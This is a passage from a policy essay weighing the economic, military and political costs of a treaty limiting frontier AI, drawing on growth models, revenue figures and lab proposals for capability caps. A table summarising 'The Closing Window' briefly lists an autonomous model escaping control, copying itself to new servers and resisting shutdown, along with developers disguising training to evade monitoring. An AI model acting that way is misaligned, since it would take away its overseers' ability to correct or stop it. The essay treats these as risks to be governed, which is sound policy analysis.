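| Soto and colleagues | Growth from software, data centres, power facilities and computers, adjusted for imports | 0.73 of 2.1 percentage points, or about a third |
| Furman | Output compared with a simulated economy without the extra data centres | 0.3% higher, or 0.6% with the rise in share prices |

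Furman comes closest to asking what a restriction would take away. Companies spend about $840 billion a year on data centres and their equipment, or 2.5 per cent of American output. He took the spending above its 2015–2022 trend, assumed that foreign suppliers provided three quarters of it, and entered the result into the Federal Reserve's main economic model. In the model, higher demand leads the central bank to raise interest rates, which discourages house building and some other investment. Official figures also show private investment outside computing and data centres falling from 16.8 to 16.1 per cent of output.

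A gain of 0.6 per cent is larger than the yearly cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out. It is about a third of what Kaufmann and Pape think Britain lost each year by suppressing the slave trade, though their estimate may be too high. If the data-centre boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, Furman's model predicts that growth would fall by about half a percentage point the next year and a quarter of a point the year after, but there would be no recession. The model treats a crash as a boom in reverse, which may be too optimistic. A limit on training would probably do less damage, because companies would still need data centres to run existing models.

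These simulations leave out the main reason to want AI, which is that it might make workers more productive. Anthropic's sales give some idea of how much customers value AI. Its revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). By the end of October, its annualized revenue was about $81 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). That is about 0.25 per cent of American output, though some of the customers are abroad. The benefit to customers may be much larger than the price they pay. Lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so customers are already keeping some of the gain.

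National productivity figures don't yet show a large effect from AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the recent improvement in American productivity mostly began before generative AI spread. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Soto and colleagues compared industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI and found that their productivity trends had changed little.

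Experiments on single tasks find gains, but a faster worker may just leave more work waiting at the next stage. In programming, for example, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test the software and persuade people to use it.

Most firms could replace AI with the staff who did the same work a few years ago, or with an older model. They could also use free models that anyone can download, though fewer than 6 per cent of consumers who used AI used one, according to surveys from early 2026 cited by Carollo and colleagues. Nobody has measured how much output would fall if every firm had to stay with the models it has now. The immediate loss would probably be small, because most firms have barely begun to use these models.

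### What armies use

Military dependence is harder to measure because armies keep much of their use secret. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together these are worth at most about 0.1 per cent of a year's defence budget, roughly the same share as the planned purchase of blinding lasers in 1995. But contract values are a poor guide to dependence, because officers can rely heavily on software that costs little.

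Much military AI is also not frontier AI. Drones in Ukraine that can lock on to a target use small, specialised models on cheap chips, and a cap on large training runs would not affect them. Military staff use frontier models to help analyse intelligence, write software and plan, work that people did without such models until recently.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives some evidence of how it sees these models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and classed the company as a supply-chain risk. A divided appeals court upheld that designation in September 2026. The Pentagon evidently thought it could manage without one leading developer, since several others sell similar models. But a government that would not accept two conditions from a supplier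 is unlikely to welcome a treaty limiting how capable the models can become.

Frontier AI will matter more to armies in the future than it does now. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, that countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems because of national security. OpenAI sells such systems, so it has a reason to stress this. Governments may still believe it, and they will resist a limit if they believe the next model will decide a war.

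### Tenfold growth or slow diffusion

Forecasts of much faster growth usually assume that AI could do all the work, so that a shortage of workers would no longer limit output. The growth rate would then depend on how much of its output the economy reinvested, roughly as

g = sv − d,

where g is the growth rate, s the share of output that people reinvest, v the yearly output from each dollar of AI and equipment, and d the share that wears out each year.

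Suppose people reinvest 20 per cent of output and 10 per cent of the equipment wears out each year. If a dollar of AI and equipment produces $1.50 of output a year, the economy grows by 20 per cent a year, about ten times the usual rate in rich countries. If it produces only 60 cents, the economy grows by 2 per cent, about the usual rate. Ordinary capital in the United States produces about 33 cents per dollar, so tenfold faster growth requires AI to be far more productive than the machines people own now. AI researchers might achieve this by improving the technology, and in some models growth then keeps accelerating. The calculation also assumes that no essential job still needs a person.

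In *AI as Normal Technology*, a project with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. He distinguishes inventing a technology from its diffusion, the process by which people and organisations adopt it and change how they work. Factories got electric motors long before they gained much from them, because owners first had to rearrange production they had designed around a single steam engine. Hospitals, courts and banks might take as long to reorganise around AI, however fast the models improve.

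The figures from 2026 are consistent with forecasts of both slow diffusion and rapid growth. Slow diffusion would explain why productivity has barely moved, but people who forecast rapid growth also expect little effect until AI can replace workers entirely. Carollo and colleagues, who do not sell AI products, think large and lasting effects on productivity are likely, but that their size and timing are uncertain. Forecasts for a new technology can be badly wrong, as early American forecasts for nuclear power were.

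If Narayanan is right, a limit on new models would do little economic harm for many years, because firms would still be learning to use the old ones. He nevertheless recommends that governments promote AI adoption and make society more resilient to accidents and misuse.

In a comment on Matthew Barnett's 2026 post comparing a pause in AI to a pause in electricity, one reader argued that if AI's general ability stopped improving at its 2027 level, growth would still rise comfortably above 5 per cent a year as companies adapted it to robots and other uses. The reader thought the remaining problems were fairly ordinary, such as deciding which robots to mass-produce and training them for particular jobs, and predicted that robots would replace at least 10 per cent of manual labour by 2030 even with a pause.

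A sceptic in the discussion did not expect 10 per cent by 2030 with or without a pause, and pointed out that many proposals would restrict the supply of AI chips, which robots also need. The main obstacle in robotics is a shortage of data on physical movement, but developers can generate some of it in simulations, which take a lot of computation. A limit on chips would therefore slow robotics, though less than it would slow language models.

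The two forecasts are far apart, and neither participant offered a calculation. The sceptic's point about chips still matters for designing a limit, because the cost depends on whether a treaty leaves enough computation for robots, medicine and other uses of existing models, or cuts the supply for everyone. Growth of 5 per cent would be more than twice what rich countries are used to, so if the reader is right, these countries could accept a halt and still grow faster than before. They might be reluctant to do so if they believed the alternative was 20 per cent.

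### Whether restriction gets harder with time

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, governments can change its course easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms and households have organised themselves around it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised governments to choose options that would be inexpensive to correct later.

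Industry already relied on CFCs when chemists discovered the danger to ozone, but governments banned them anyway. Restricting a technology late can therefore work if substitutes appear and owners can keep their existing equipment for a while. Opponents of geoengineering acted early and prevented the experiments that might have shown whether they were right.

AI in 2026 is still at an early stage by this standard. Soto and colleagues describe an economy that is building data centres but has not yet changed much in how people work. One sign of future dependence is that firms with more exposure to AI seem to be hiring fewer young people. If junior staff never learn the work, employers will later have fewer experienced people who could do it in place of AI.

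In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He lists fifteen developments and judges how easily governments could reverse each one. Barnett, who is not the Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to frontier AI development.

| Development | How it would weaken a limit | Could governments reverse it? |
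|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | | |
| Officials lose track of existing chips | Smugglers, stockpiling states or military sites hide enough for a large training run | With difficulty |
| Officials lose track of new chips | More countries learn to make them | With difficulty |
| Developers evade monitoring | They disguise training as permitted work, or rivals suspect that they do | Yes |
| **Limits on training** | | |
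| Training spreads across sites | Developers combine many small clusters that are each legal | With difficulty |
| Algorithms improve | A dangerous model takes less computation each year | Almost impossible |
| New methods appear | Models gain ability from a new design, or from running for longer | Almost impossible |
| Limits on research fail | Researchers move abroad or join secret state programmes | With difficulty |
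| **Dangerous models** | | |
| A developer trains one | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
| The model leaks or goes public | Anyone with a small cluster can run it | Almost impossible |
| An autonomous model escapes control | It copies itself to new servers and resists shutdown | Almost impossible |
| **Politics** | | |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Users, firms and armies oppose limits | With difficulty |
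| AI companies gain influence | They lobby, and may use AI to persuade voters | Yes |
| States refuse inspections | Rivals cannot trust one another | Yes |
| Threats against cheats lack credibility | States expect no punishment | Yes |
| World politics changes | More states build advanced AI, or the United States and China go to war | With difficulty |

Economic dependence is one of the fifteen developments, and Peter Barnett thinks governments could reverse it, though with difficulty. The developments he considers almost impossible to reverse involve knowledge and copies of models. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. The leading downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Developers also save many copies during training, so even an honest government could not prove to a rival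 that it had deleted every copy of a model.

Better algorithms could weaken a cap on computation much faster than Scher and colleagues assumed. They used a threefold yearly saving in computation, the lowest of the estimates Peter Barnett cites. The highest is sixtyfold, which would allow a hundredfold saving in little more than a year. Eventually a single consumer chip might be enough to do what the cap was meant to prevent, and officials could not monitor every one.

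The developments also make each other worse. If officials lose track of chips, hidden clusters become more useful to anyone with a better algorithm. If inspectors cannot trust the devices that monitor chips, states might have to switch the chips off and let rivals confirm they are off. People would then lose the AI they already use, which would hurt a country that depended on it far more than a ban on new models alone would.

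If existing models stay legal, growing dependence on AI does not necessarily make a limit on new ones much more expensive, because a country would lose only the value the new models would have added. But investors are building data centres because they expect models to keep improving, and they would lose money even if existing models kept running.

His ratings are judgments, and he admits that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance. Some of the political trends could also reverse. Job losses and misuse may turn voters against AI, and a serious accident could persuade governments that the danger is real. The technical developments will not reverse, because researchers will not forget a more efficient algorithm. This is a good reason to prepare early by tracking chips, keeping their production in few places and developing ways to monitor their use. These steps would be a small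 burden now and would not commit a government to a halt.

### Companies that propose limits on themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic would be among the largest losers from a limit on frontier AI, yet both have proposed ways to slow down. In OpenAI's November statement, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding.

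OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a measure for such limits earlier that month. Before developers teach a model to be a useful assistant, they train it to predict text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to each piece of text that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so developers could agree not to go below a certain level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

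Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures, which developers rarely share, and offered to work on common measures. He wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily manipulate it, and that a limit on it would push them towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn by trial and error to write code or solve scientific problems. Models can become much more capable at this stage while their original loss stays the same. The naval treaty of 1922 had a similar weakness, because it capped battleships and navies competed in cruisers instead.

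Anthropic had already proposed other measures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for developers to coordinate on the pace of frontier AI development.

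These proposals are evidence against the idea that beneficiaries will always resist limits on a central technology, although some critics suspect that the leading firms expect regulation to protect them from competitors. But they are only proposals, and the two companies have not agreed on a measure or a number. OpenAI also says in the same statement that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. A limit on superintelligence would let both companies keep selling everything they sell now. DuPont came to support limits on CFCs when it expected to profit from the replacements, and AI companies might similarly accept a limit that let them keep profiting from weaker models.

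### Debts, voters and China

Anthropic's finances show how hard it could be to keep such a promise. The company has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, compared with its current revenue of about $81 billion. Revenue could keep growing if more firms adopted existing models, but competitors are cutting prices, and raising prices would be much harder without a better product. A strict limit would therefore threaten Anthropic's ability to pay its suppliers, who would have their own reasons to oppose the limit.

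Public opinion may push the other way. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, after candidates from both parties campaigned on jobs lost to AI, the effect of data centres on electricity bills, and children's use of chatbots. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, and groups that favoured safety rules did well. Strong legislation is now more likely, although it would still need President Trump's signature. But AI seems to have decided few votes outside some local contests. Voters also complained mostly about harms they could already see, which Congress could address with rules on chatbots and data centres without restricting the training of frontier models.

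China is the main reason American politicians might reject a limit they would otherwise accept. Chinese developers have produced many of the best downloadable models, which are only months behind the leading American ones. If the United States stopped alone for a year, it could lose its lead. But the small number of leading countries makes an agreement easier to imagine. The United States and China dominate AI and world politics, so each could bring its allies into a treaty. The Americans and Soviets accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. *The Closing Window* warns that this advantage may not last, because an agreement will need more parties as other countries learn to build advanced AI or drift away from the two powers.
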